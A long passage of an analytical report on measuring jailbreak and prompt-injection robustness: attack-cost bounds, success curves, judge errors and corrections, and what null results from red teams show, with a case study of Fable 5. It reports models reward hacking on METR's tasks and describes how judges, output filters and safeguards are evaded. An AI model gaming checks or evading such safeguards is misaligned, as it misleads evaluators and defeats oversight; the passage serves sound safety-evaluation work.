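Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held" in the sense that the search ended before it broke either model. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that only a lower bound is known. For Fable 5, the cost of breaking the model in this way is more than about $14,000. It would be wrong to treat that cost as infinite or to enter it as $14,000 in an average.

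The bound is $14,200 for Fable 5 and Sol in all five domains, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. It reflects the size of FAR.AI's search, so the shared figure is not evidence that Fable 5 and Sol are equally strong.

Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. This claim is too strong because their formula gives an average cost, and some attackers will find the jailbreak for less. If the average is $14,200 and attackers try combinations in random order, an attacker with a tenth of that has roughly a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten such attackers succeeds is about 63%.

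The bound also applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models but cost much more to run. A skilled person might also be cheaper than random search. AISI's harder case took seven hours, which would cost $3,500 at an assumed $500 an hour, although the model tested was an older one. By the time AISI published its report, which covers models released up to October 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

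### Curves and forecasts

A tester can avoid choosing a single budget by publishing the success rate at several. One set of runs is enough. If a goal succeeded *c* times in *n* attempts, the chance that *K* of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Averaging this over all goals gives one point on the curve for each *K* up to *n*. For Opus 5 in the graphical interface, the curve starts at 0.54%, reaches 3.9% at 10 attempts and 7.1% at 50, and is flat from there to 200. The one weak scenario breaks early and nothing else does. A single figure at 200 attempts would hide how little the last 150 added. This calculation ignores the order of the attempts, so for an attacker that learns, testers should record when each success actually happened.

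The ranking of two attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. One had the higher success rate with a single attempt, but the other had overtaken it by 15 attempts, so reporting only one of those budgets would have hidden the change.

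Testing thousands of attempts per goal is expensive, so Feng and colleagues tried to predict the results from a hundred. They assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large budgets, this leads to a simple rule for getting from *n* attempts to *N*:

share unbroken after *N* ≈ share unbroken after *n* × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ

The exponent α comes from fitting the distribution to the observed successes. When many goals have almost no chance of succeeding on a given attempt, α is small and the curve rises slowly. If the attacker has not achieved 60% of goals after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 30% should remain after 1,000. In the paper's tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

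The goals that attackers almost never achieve matter most for such forecasts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreak attempts on several models using 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with more attempts, as the formula for a single goal predicts. The average over prompts usually shrank much more slowly, because the prompts still unbroken after many attempts were the hardest ones. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt broke within the attempt budget, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the average's decline.

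A small test reveals least about goals that rarely succeed. After 100 failures, a tester can't distinguish a goal that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts from one that never does. For example, the two published figures for Opus 5 on the prompt injection benchmark fit two different forecasts. If only 3.3% of cases are vulnerable, the success rate never exceeds 3.3%. A Beta distribution can also fit both figures, but under it the rate rises to about 7% at 200 attempts and 10% at 1,000. It gives every goal some chance of success, so the forecast rate eventually approaches 100%, which is too pessimistic for a system that blocks some goals completely.

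Forecasts also fail when the attempts stop resembling those in the test. For instance, providers can suspend accounts. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time and each failure carries a 10% risk of a permanent ban, the attacker's overall chance of success can't exceed 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10), or about 17%, however many attempts they planned. An attacker who can easily open new accounts escapes this limit. A new idea can also raise the chance of success, as when AISI's expert found an attack after hours without one, at a time that no curve fitted to the early failures would have predicted.

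Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values apply to a particular set of requests and combination of attack, model and judge, and may change if the requests do. Their main test was also a tenfold extrapolation, which provides little evidence of how well the method would predict results for a budget a thousand times larger than the one tested.

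## How success is judged

To count successful attempts, a tester needs a criterion for success and a judge to apply it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely state a precise criterion. Without one, testers can't measure a judge's accuracy because they have no right answers to compare its verdicts with.

Suppose a model answers a request for malicious code with a program that doesn't run. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label outputs by whether the model showed an intent to comply, so the broken program would count as harmful. GAO asked whether the information was feasible to use in an attack, so the same program would probably not count. Both verdicts are reasonable, because judging intent suits a study of how reliably a model refuses, while judging feasibility suits a study of how much it helps an attacker.

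### What different judges miss

Testers use five main kinds of judge, and each makes its own typical errors.

| Judge | What it may wrongly count as a success | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | A refusal in words that are not on its list | A harmful answer that includes a listed refusal phrase |
| Trained classifier | Garbled or unusual text | Harmful content in a style that was rare in its training data |
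| Language model with a rubric | An answer that sounds compliant but contains nothing useful | Harm that takes expertise to recognise |
| Human expert | A plausible answer that would fail in practice | Harm outside the expert's field, or deep in a long record |
| Check of the environment's state | The right end state, reached in a way the tester did not intend | Harm in a place the program does not check |

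A state check measures what happened rather than what the model wrote. In a prompt injection test, a program can check whether the agent sent a confidential file to the attacker's address. This avoids most problems of interpretation, but the program will miss a file sent to a different address. It will also record nothing if the agent tried to send the file but a network fault stopped it, and the success criterion must specify whether that attempt counts. Many harms, such as hateful text, have no end state to check.

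Keyword rules take little compute and always give the same verdict on the same response, so they remain common in automated tools. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran the open-source scanner Garak, whose own judges are mostly rules, against three models in 25 categories of attack. They then had a language model judge the same responses using a general rubric. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. Because the responses were the same, the differences came only from the judges.

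A second language model acted as a verifier to estimate which judge was right. Across the 22 categories, Garak's judges agreed with the verifier 72% of the time, and the first language model agreed with it 89% of the time. Garak's judges did better in four categories, including the one that tests for known virus and spam signatures, where they matched the verifier every time, presumably because a signature is a fixed string. In the "Misleading" category they matched it only 2% of the time. Guessing would have matched it much more often, so Garak's judges must have been measuring something close to the opposite of what the verifier measured.

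The 89% may overstate how well the language model did, because the verifier was also a language model and could make the same mistakes. The verifier agreed with a human, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 responses.

### How judge errors change the rate

Two error rates describe a judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Let α be the true success rate. A share α of the responses are real successes, and the judge marks TPR × α of them. The remaining 1 − α are failures, and the judge marks FPR × (1 − α) of those. Adding the two gives

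expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

This version assumes one response per goal and the same error rates for every response.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Both systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The table shows the calculation for 100 responses from each system, using the error rates that those figures imply.

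| | TPR | FPR | Real successes marked (of 50) | Failures marked (of 50) | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 38 | 8 | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 45 | 15 | 60% |

The judge makes 20 errors on each system, so its accuracy is the same on both. But it mostly counts successes as failures on System A and failures as successes on System B. A tester who checks only the judge's overall accuracy would see no problem, and a larger test would make the false difference between the systems look more certain.

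A judge's accuracy can vary with the system being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. Accuracy can also vary with the attack. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a prompt, which may cause the model to produce odd text that a judge mistakes for compliance, making the attack seem stronger than it is.

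Even a judge with the same error rates everywhere distorts the results. If it detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 4% of failed ones as successes, the measured attack success rate would be 4% for a perfectly safe system and 90% for one that always fails. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below about 29% and too low when it is above that. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that the raw rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. Strictly, the two kinds of error also cancel out when the true rate is about 29%, but a tester has no way of knowing when that is the case.

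### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the same judge reports an ASR of 5%, the estimated true ASR is (5% − 4%) / (90% − 4%), or about 1.2%. In 1,000 responses, about 12 would be real successes. The judge would catch 10 or 11 of them and wrongly count about 40 failures as successes. Four in five of the reported successes would be errors, although the judge misjudges only 4% of all responses.

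Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. The tester estimates the TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have labelled. The paper also gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the labelling between real successes and failures to shorten the interval.

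The correction fails when the TPR equals the FPR, because the formula then divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) lists as a formal condition that the two rates differ. When they are equal, the judge is as likely to mark a real failure as a success as it is to mark a real success as one, so its verdicts carry no information about the true rate. A judge that is only slightly better is nearly as useless. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50%, a one-percentage-point error in the measured ASR becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

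The correction is also unreliable when the ASR is close to the FPR, which is common with well-defended systems. Suppose the 4% comes from a calibration set in which the judge wrongly marked 8 of 200 harmless outputs. A 95% interval for the FPR then runs from about 1.7% to 7.7%. With an FPR of 1.7%, an ASR of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 3.7%. If the FPR is 7.7%, the formula gives a negative number, which a tester can only interpret as a rate near zero. Two hundred labels are therefore too few to determine whether this system fails on about one response in 30 or hardly ever, and sampling error in the 5% adds further uncertainty.

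More labels would narrow the interval, but only if they come from outputs like those the attacks produce. A calibration set of ordinary conversations measures the judge's error rates only on that kind of text, and attacks can produce text that looks quite different.

### False positives over many attempts

When an attacker gets many attempts, the judge also gets many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a system never gives a harmful answer and the judge has an FPR of 1%, with independent errors. By the same reasoning as for repeated attempts, the chance that the judge marks at least one of 100 harmless responses as a success is

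1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A tester who tried 50 goals against this perfectly safe system would report, on average, about 32 as achieved. A one-shot test with the same judge would give an ASR of about 1%.

A real judge's errors are not independent, so 63% is an upper limit, as it was for attacks on goals of uneven difficulty. If the judge always misreads refusals to one request in 100 and never misreads the others, the false success rate stays at 1%. But one attack that Schwinn and colleagues studied samples up to 10,000 responses per request, and with that many, a false positive rate of 0.01% is enough to reach 63% if errors are independent.

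Some attacks make judge errors a bigger problem because they use the judge to guide their search. An attack program that keeps whatever the judge scores highest will collect the judge's mistakes along with real successes. Schwinn and colleagues call this "judge hacking" and stress that the attacks they tested do it only as a side effect. They recommend collecting several responses that the judge marks as harmful for each request, rather than stopping at the first. If each marked response has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, five of them give a 71% chance that at least one is. Having a person read the marked responses is safer still, because a judge that wrongly marks one harmless response to a request may well do the same with the next.

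### Checking judges against people

Schwinn and colleagues tested how often automated judges are wrong under attack by running five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. They collected 6,642 human labels on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted scores of 3 (partial compliance) and above as harmful. They compared four automated judges with the human labels on a subset of 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless. Guessing would score 50% on this subset, and the paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

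This result depends heavily on which outputs people labelled. To save effort, the researchers first ran another automated judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, and sent people only the outputs it marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, though the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. The harmless half of the comparison therefore consists entirely of StrongREJECT's mistakes. Because StrongREJECT marked every output in the comparison as harmful, it would score exactly 50%, and judges that tend to make the same mistakes would do little better.

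The near-chance figure shows that the judges are poor at telling real successes from false ones among outputs that seem successful, the ones that determine an attack success rate (ASR). Their accuracy across all outputs could be much higher. If an attack produced 9,000 plain refusals that a judge always recognised and 1,000 harder outputs on which it was right 55% of the time, the judge's overall accuracy would be 95.5%. The study cannot show how often judges miss harm, because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT had passed as harmless.

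For one small model, the attack that samples thousands of responses had the highest attack success rate (ASR) before correction and the lowest after it. The researchers corrected each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of responses marked harmful that really are harmful. This is reasonable when each request has one marked response, but it lowers the ASR too much when a request has several, because only one of them has to be really harmful for the attack to succeed.

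Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Another check looked at outputs that three of the four judges had all misjudged. If errors were independent, the fourth judge's accuracy would be the same on these outputs as on the rest, but one judge's fell from 59% to 30%. A majority vote among such judges mostly repeats their shared mistakes.

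*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 outputs, half of them harmful, and then had a language model rewrite the outputs in other styles. A person who labelled the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed which outputs were harmful. When the outputs were rewritten to read like stories, the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, missed 18 of the 50 harmful ones, up from 6, and wrongly flagged 7 of the harmless ones, down from 11. The measured attack success rate on the same content would therefore fall from 55% to 39%, and a model that tends to answer in stories would look safer than one that answers plainly.

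The effect varied between judges. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, while Llama Guard missed one fewer but raised three more false alarms. Changes of a few outputs out of 50 could be due to chance. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. Eiras and colleagues also altered the outputs deliberately to mislead the judge. WildGuard had been the most accurate judge on the original outputs, at 93%, but it missed all 50 harmful outputs after they were altered this way. A judge that scores well on ordinary outputs can therefore still fail against an attacker who targets it.

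*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports more favourable results from a comparison of six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses to jailbreaks. JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each, was the most accurate. It matched the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second on both. Judges that rely on a single verdict from a language model did worse, which suggests that breaking the decision into parts helps.

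The researchers who made each of the two sets had also proposed one of the six judges, so each set may reflect the same ideas about success as their judge. JADES led on both sets, including the one made by a rival judge's creators, so this overlap probably does not explain its lead. But the responses were all in English and came from older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

Mu's second set excludes refusals and contains 73 successes among 330 responses. On this set JailbreakBench, one of the single-verdict judges, was 85.5% accurate. The published scores imply that it marked 85 responses as successes, of which 55 were real and 30 were not, and that it missed 18. This would give an ASR of 25.8%, compared with a true rate of 22.1%. The two rates are fairly close because most of the errors cancel, but more than a third of the responses it marked as successes were not. The small error in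 the ASR therefore understates the problem for a researcher who uses those responses as examples of working attacks or as training data for a defence.

The HarmBench classifier appears in all three studies, and its accuracy depends on the outputs it has to judge.

| Study | Outputs | Accuracy of the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mu | 400 responses to jailbreaks, including refusals | 88.3% |
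| Eiras and colleagues | 100 outputs, half harmful | 83% |
| Eiras and colleagues | The same 100, rewritten as stories | 75% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Gemma 27B's answers to plain requests, all marked harmful by StrongREJECT | 58% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests, all marked harmful by StrongREJECT | 45% |

A judge's accuracy, like an attack success rate, thus depends on the conditions of the test. A judge's name, like a model's, can also fail to identify exactly what was used. "StrongREJECT" in Mu's comparison is a rubric applied by a general language model, whereas Schwinn and colleagues used a separate fine-tuned scorer with the same name. The rubric's good result is little evidence that the fine-tuned scorer is accurate.

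### Asking the same judge again

A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same response because it, too, has a temperature setting. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured this effect for four attacks, with two versions of Llama Guard as judges. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge labelled it harmful in all *k* evaluations. Increasing *k* from one to ten lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points. The ASR did not fall when the judge's temperature was 0, so the drop came from randomness in the judge.

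When an attack counted as successful only if the judge called the response harmful in all ten evaluations, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, was for an attack carried out over several conversation turns. The paper's introduction describes the 54 points as inflation of the one-shot ASR, but its results describe a fall under the stricter rule. A fall is expected, because a judge that calls a response harmful 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

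Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single evaluation overstates attack success. Their data show that the judge's verdicts are inconsistent, but they had no human labels to check which were right. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row will remove some false positives but also discard real successes that the judge marks as harmless even once. Taking the majority of ten verdicts would reduce the noise without favouring either answer. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts repeatable, including its mistakes. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because at least part of the experiment used only 10 prompts, so one changed verdict moved the attack success rate by 10 percentage points.

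The study still gives a good reason to report the judge's temperature and the number of verdicts behind each success. Two teams could use the same judge on the same outputs and publish very different rates if these settings differed. Different scoring rules, like those in Gringras's experiment, could have the same effect.

### Successes that should not count

Tests of what a model can do have the same weakness, even when a program checks the result. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs to complete tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, and automatic checks can score them. But a model may pass a check by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

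OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff look for suspicious runs by hand and with language models and keyword searches, and several people review each flagged run before it is rescored. Any reward hacks that these checks miss would still inflate the estimate.

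The GPT-5.4 case concerns both the judge and the criterion for success. The automatic checks correctly marked the model's work as passing. The mistake was to treat passing as equivalent to doing the task as intended.

What to do with a disqualified run is a further choice, and it can matter more than any other part of the calculation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) published the results of three rules:

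| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to complete the task honestly. Excluding such runs avoids assuming that it would have failed, but this left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes measures the model's ability to pass the test by any means. METR considers none of the three results a robust measurement, and it relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. The cheating is also a safety finding, since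 METR detected it more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

Even a strict automatic check can overstate success when nobody cheats, because code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. METR found that AI agents score substantially lower when people grade their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

### Disagreement between people

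All these comparisons treat human labels as the truth, but people also disagree about harm. Three annotators labelled each response in Mu's first set, and their agreement was 0.823 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). That is good but not complete agreement, and Mu accepts that some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Chouldechova and colleagues point to stereotyping and hate speech as areas where people dispute what counts as harm. In Garak's "Topic" category, neither the scanner's rule nor any of the language models agreed with the verifier more than 63% of the time. Erez and colleagues suggest that when every judge does badly, the success criterion may be ambiguous.

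A judge can still get the success rate wrong when people disagree about what counts as success, because much of that disagreement is about where to draw the line, and a tester can write the line down. Schwinn and colleagues counted partial compliance as harmful, and so did Mu. Someone who thinks only substantial help should count can disagree with that choice and still check whether the judge applied it correctly. If the labels use a graded scale, the tester can publish the rate for both cut-offs, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on the definition.

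How often people agree with each other limits how strictly one can grade a judge. If two careful people agree on 93% of outputs, a judge that agrees with one of them 92% of the time is doing about as well as the other person. Without the 93% figure, readers cannot tell whether the judge's 92% reflects a flawed judge or a vague criterion.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each combination of target system and jailbreak method, since an average can hide differences like the one between Systems A and B. To measure an FPR of about 4% with a standard error of one percentage point, a tester needs labels for roughly 380 harmless outputs for each combination. Four models and five attacks make 20 combinations, which would require about 7,700 labels, more than Schwinn and colleagues collected in total.

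When successes are rare, reviewers can use fewer human labels by checking every response that the judge marked as harmful and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge marks 50 of 1,000 responses, and reviewers confirm 10 of them. They then read 200 of the other 950 and find 2 harmful ones, which suggests that the judge missed about 9 or 10. The estimated rate is about 2%, and it does not rely on error rates measured on other responses. The number of misses is the most uncertain part of the estimate. It could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to about 30, so any further labels should go to responses that the judge passed.

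## What "no breach found" shows

Sometimes the judge marks no successes at all, and the test ends in a null result. Readers usually want to know something more, namely whether real attackers could find a breach. To get from "no breach found" to "no breach within reach of real attackers", they have to assume four things:

1. The tested bundle is the one that attackers will face.
2. The testers were at least as able as those attackers.
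3. The testers' search would probably have found a breach if there had been one.
4. The judge would have recognised the breach.

Any of these assumptions can be false, and the result would look the same. A developer may replace a classifier after the test. A judge may mark a real breach as a refusal. Skilled testers may search too briefly or in the wrong place. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's search, but it stopped at about $14,000 and left out adaptive attacks.

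Testers' methods also go out of date. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, describes a January 2026 result in which Anthropic's safeguards withstood 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak. In February, AISI developed a stronger automated technique that later attackers could use but the January testers could not have.

### Zero successes in random trials

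For random trials, there is a simple rule for what a null result supports. Suppose each of *n* attempts is an independent draw from the same population of attacks, and a share *p* of that population succeeds. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester can rule out any *p* so large that a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining *p* solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

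upper bound on *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If n trials produce no breach, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 300 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. The tester needs 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.1%.

The rule suits questions about ordinary use. If a company samples 300 customer conversations at random and a reliable judge finds no harmful answers, probably fewer than 1% of such conversations contain one.

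Random testing can miss weaknesses that an attacker would find by learning from failed attempts. If ten of a million possible prompts get past a safeguard, a tester who tries 15,000 at random has about an 86% chance of missing all ten. An attacker who could rule out half of the remaining prompts with every failure would narrow the million down to ten in about 17 tries. Real feedback is much less informative, but it can still be enough for an attacker to succeed where random trials fail.

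Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Fable 5 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence with both fixed templates and a program that revised its prompts after seeing the model's answers. The test used 7,826 harmful requests, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful. The fixed templates succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts (0.04%), while the program succeeded on 393 of the 7,826 requests (5.0%). The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the second is per request and the program could try several prompts on each. Running more of the same templates would have made the 0.04% more precise, but would not have shown how often the program could succeed.

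### 15,000 attacks on an output filter

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reports a null result from an attacker that searches for better prompts. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. They put three secrets, such as a database access ID, into a model's system prompt and had an attack program try to extract them. The program sent ten prompts per round and used the five best to write new ones.

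One of the defences was an output filter, which blocks any response that contains text from the system prompt. The researchers tested it alone and combined with the other defences, in three runs of 500 rounds per set-up. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks each would make 30,000.

If the attacks in the 15,000 trials were independent draws from a fixed population, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that no more than about 0.02% of attacks from that population, or one in 5,000, would cause a leak. At that rate, an attacker who made 5,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one leak.

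The attacks were not independent, because the program built each round on the last, so one could instead treat each of the six runs as a single draw. The approximation is poor for so few draws, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39% on the chance that another run of the same kind would cause a leak. The study did not test other kinds of attacker, and neither bound covers them. Examples are a person who knows how the filter works, a program built on a stronger model, or someone who attacks over several turns of conversation.

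A long run without a major leak can mean little. One defence, which placed security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt, leaked only fragments until round 277, when the program extracted nearly everything. A tester who stopped one round earlier would have seen 2,760 attacks without a major leak and calculated an upper bound of about 0.11% on the rate of such leaks. That bound might well have been correct, since one major leak in 2,770 attacks is a rate of only 0.04%, but one was enough for the attacker.

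The attack program was reasonably strong, since it broke the four other single defences within 250 rounds. The bigger weakness is the judge, a scoring program that counted a leak only if the response contained a secret, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter blocks responses that contain the same kinds of text, so almost nothing that would count as a leak could get through, however good the attacker was. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that the filter and the scoring program both miss secrets that the model rewords or encodes. A better test would have the attacker submit its best guess at each secret and check it against the real value.

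When the researchers removed the filter from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused leaks, all of them minor, but none did with the filter in place. The filter therefore seems to stop the model from revealing its system prompt word for word, but the study does not show that the secrets are safe.

### What a failed search tells us

When testers search instead of sampling, the most important quantity is their power, the probability that they would find and recognise a breach if one existed. Suppose that half of 100 similar systems have a breach and that testers have a power of 60%. They find a breach in 30 of the 50 vulnerable systems and miss it in the other 20. They also find nothing in the 50 systems without a breach. Of the 70 systems where they find nothing, 20 have a breach, so finding nothing lowers the probability of a breach from 50% to about 29%.

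In general, if *b* is the probability of a breach before the test and *d* is the testers' power, then

probability of a breach after a null result = *b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)]

| Testers' power | After a null result, starting from 50% | After a null result, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

The test's power falls if the judge misses breaches. If the search would reach an existing breach 60% of the time and the judge would recognise it 80% of the time, the power is 48%. The probability that a breach exists after a null result is then 34% instead of 29%.

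The probability of a breach before testing depends on what counts as a breach. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. If so, some breach almost certainly exists, and a test that finds none hardly changes that probability. It is more useful to ask whether an attacker with a given skill and budget could find a breach. This is less likely to begin with, and testers with more time and better access than the attacker may have a high chance of finding any breach the attacker could. If they find none, that can be fairly strong evidence that, for example, a skilled person could not break the system in a week.

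### Measuring the testers' power

Red teams rarely report their power, and the 60% in the example is invented. A developer can measure a red team's power by secretly planting flaws in test copies of the safeguards and counting how many the team finds. For instance, the developer might leave one kind of request out of a classifier's training data.

If the team finds six of ten planted flaws, its estimated power is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 88%. Over that range, a null result would lower a 50% starting probability that the system has a flaw to between 42% and 11%. Ten planted flaws are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to identify a team that finds almost nothing. Making the planted flaws realistic is harder, because developers can plant only flaws they can think of, and an unexpected flaw may be much harder to find.

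Another check is to run the same attacker against a system known to be weaker. Anthropic did this with an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete short cyber tasks. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic chose tasks that older models could usually complete, so failures on Fable 5 probably came from refusals and blocks rather than a lack of ability. The comparison is good evidence that Fable 5 resists this attacker better than the older models, but it does not show how often the attacker would find a rare flaw in strong safeguards.

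A second team can also help estimate the first team's power. If the second team independently finds five breaches and the first team had found three of them, the first team's power is roughly 60%. This estimate will usually be too high, because both teams tend to find the easy breaches. A team's record is weaker evidence of its power. Anthropic reports that government red teamers developed a universal jailbreak against earlier versions of its safeguards, so a null result from them would mean more than one from a team that has never found anything.

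### The Claude Fable 5 case

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, the technology news site ITPro quoted Anthropic's claim that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". A bug bounty pays outsiders for successful attacks. The system card gives more detail on this and other tests of the cyber safeguards.

| Testers | System | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
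| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions within hours; later, some multi-step attacks, but no reliable way to complete long tasks |
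| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days to adapt an earlier attack, and five on AISI's new technique | Jailbreaks on one complex task and several simpler ones; no universal jailbreak |

The 1,000 hours were spent on Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe (a detector that reads a model's internal activity). Anthropic calls the two systems similar but not identical.

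The bounty participants also lacked some advantages that real attackers have. They had no API access, so they could not automate their attacks heavily, and they could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. AISI got answers to single questions within hours, while none of the private bounty's 2,000 submissions succeeded. This difference may not be due to skill alone, because the bounty required participants to complete whole tasks, which is harder.

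Even if the systems were identical and the attackers equally able, 1,000 hours without a breach would not rule out a later one. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, the 3/*n* rule limits that rate to about three per 1,000 hours. A thousand outsiders who each spent one hour on the new model would together spend as many hours as the whole bounty, and the null result is compatible with their finding as many as three universal jailbreaks.

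Within days of Fable 5's release, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaks, claimed to have broken the model and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The first objection is about which system was tested, since another model's response does not show a breach of Fable 5. The second is about what counts as a breach. Anthropic said that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, and that the hacker had only persuaded the model to stop refusing.

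Anthropic added that a review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content. This is another null result, and it depends on how well the company's monitoring detects misuse. In October, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, by Anthropic researchers Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), reported that since June a new monitoring method had revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This suggests that the monitoring available in June could miss a lot of misuse, though it does not contradict the June review, because misuse need not involve a breach of Fable 5's classifiers.

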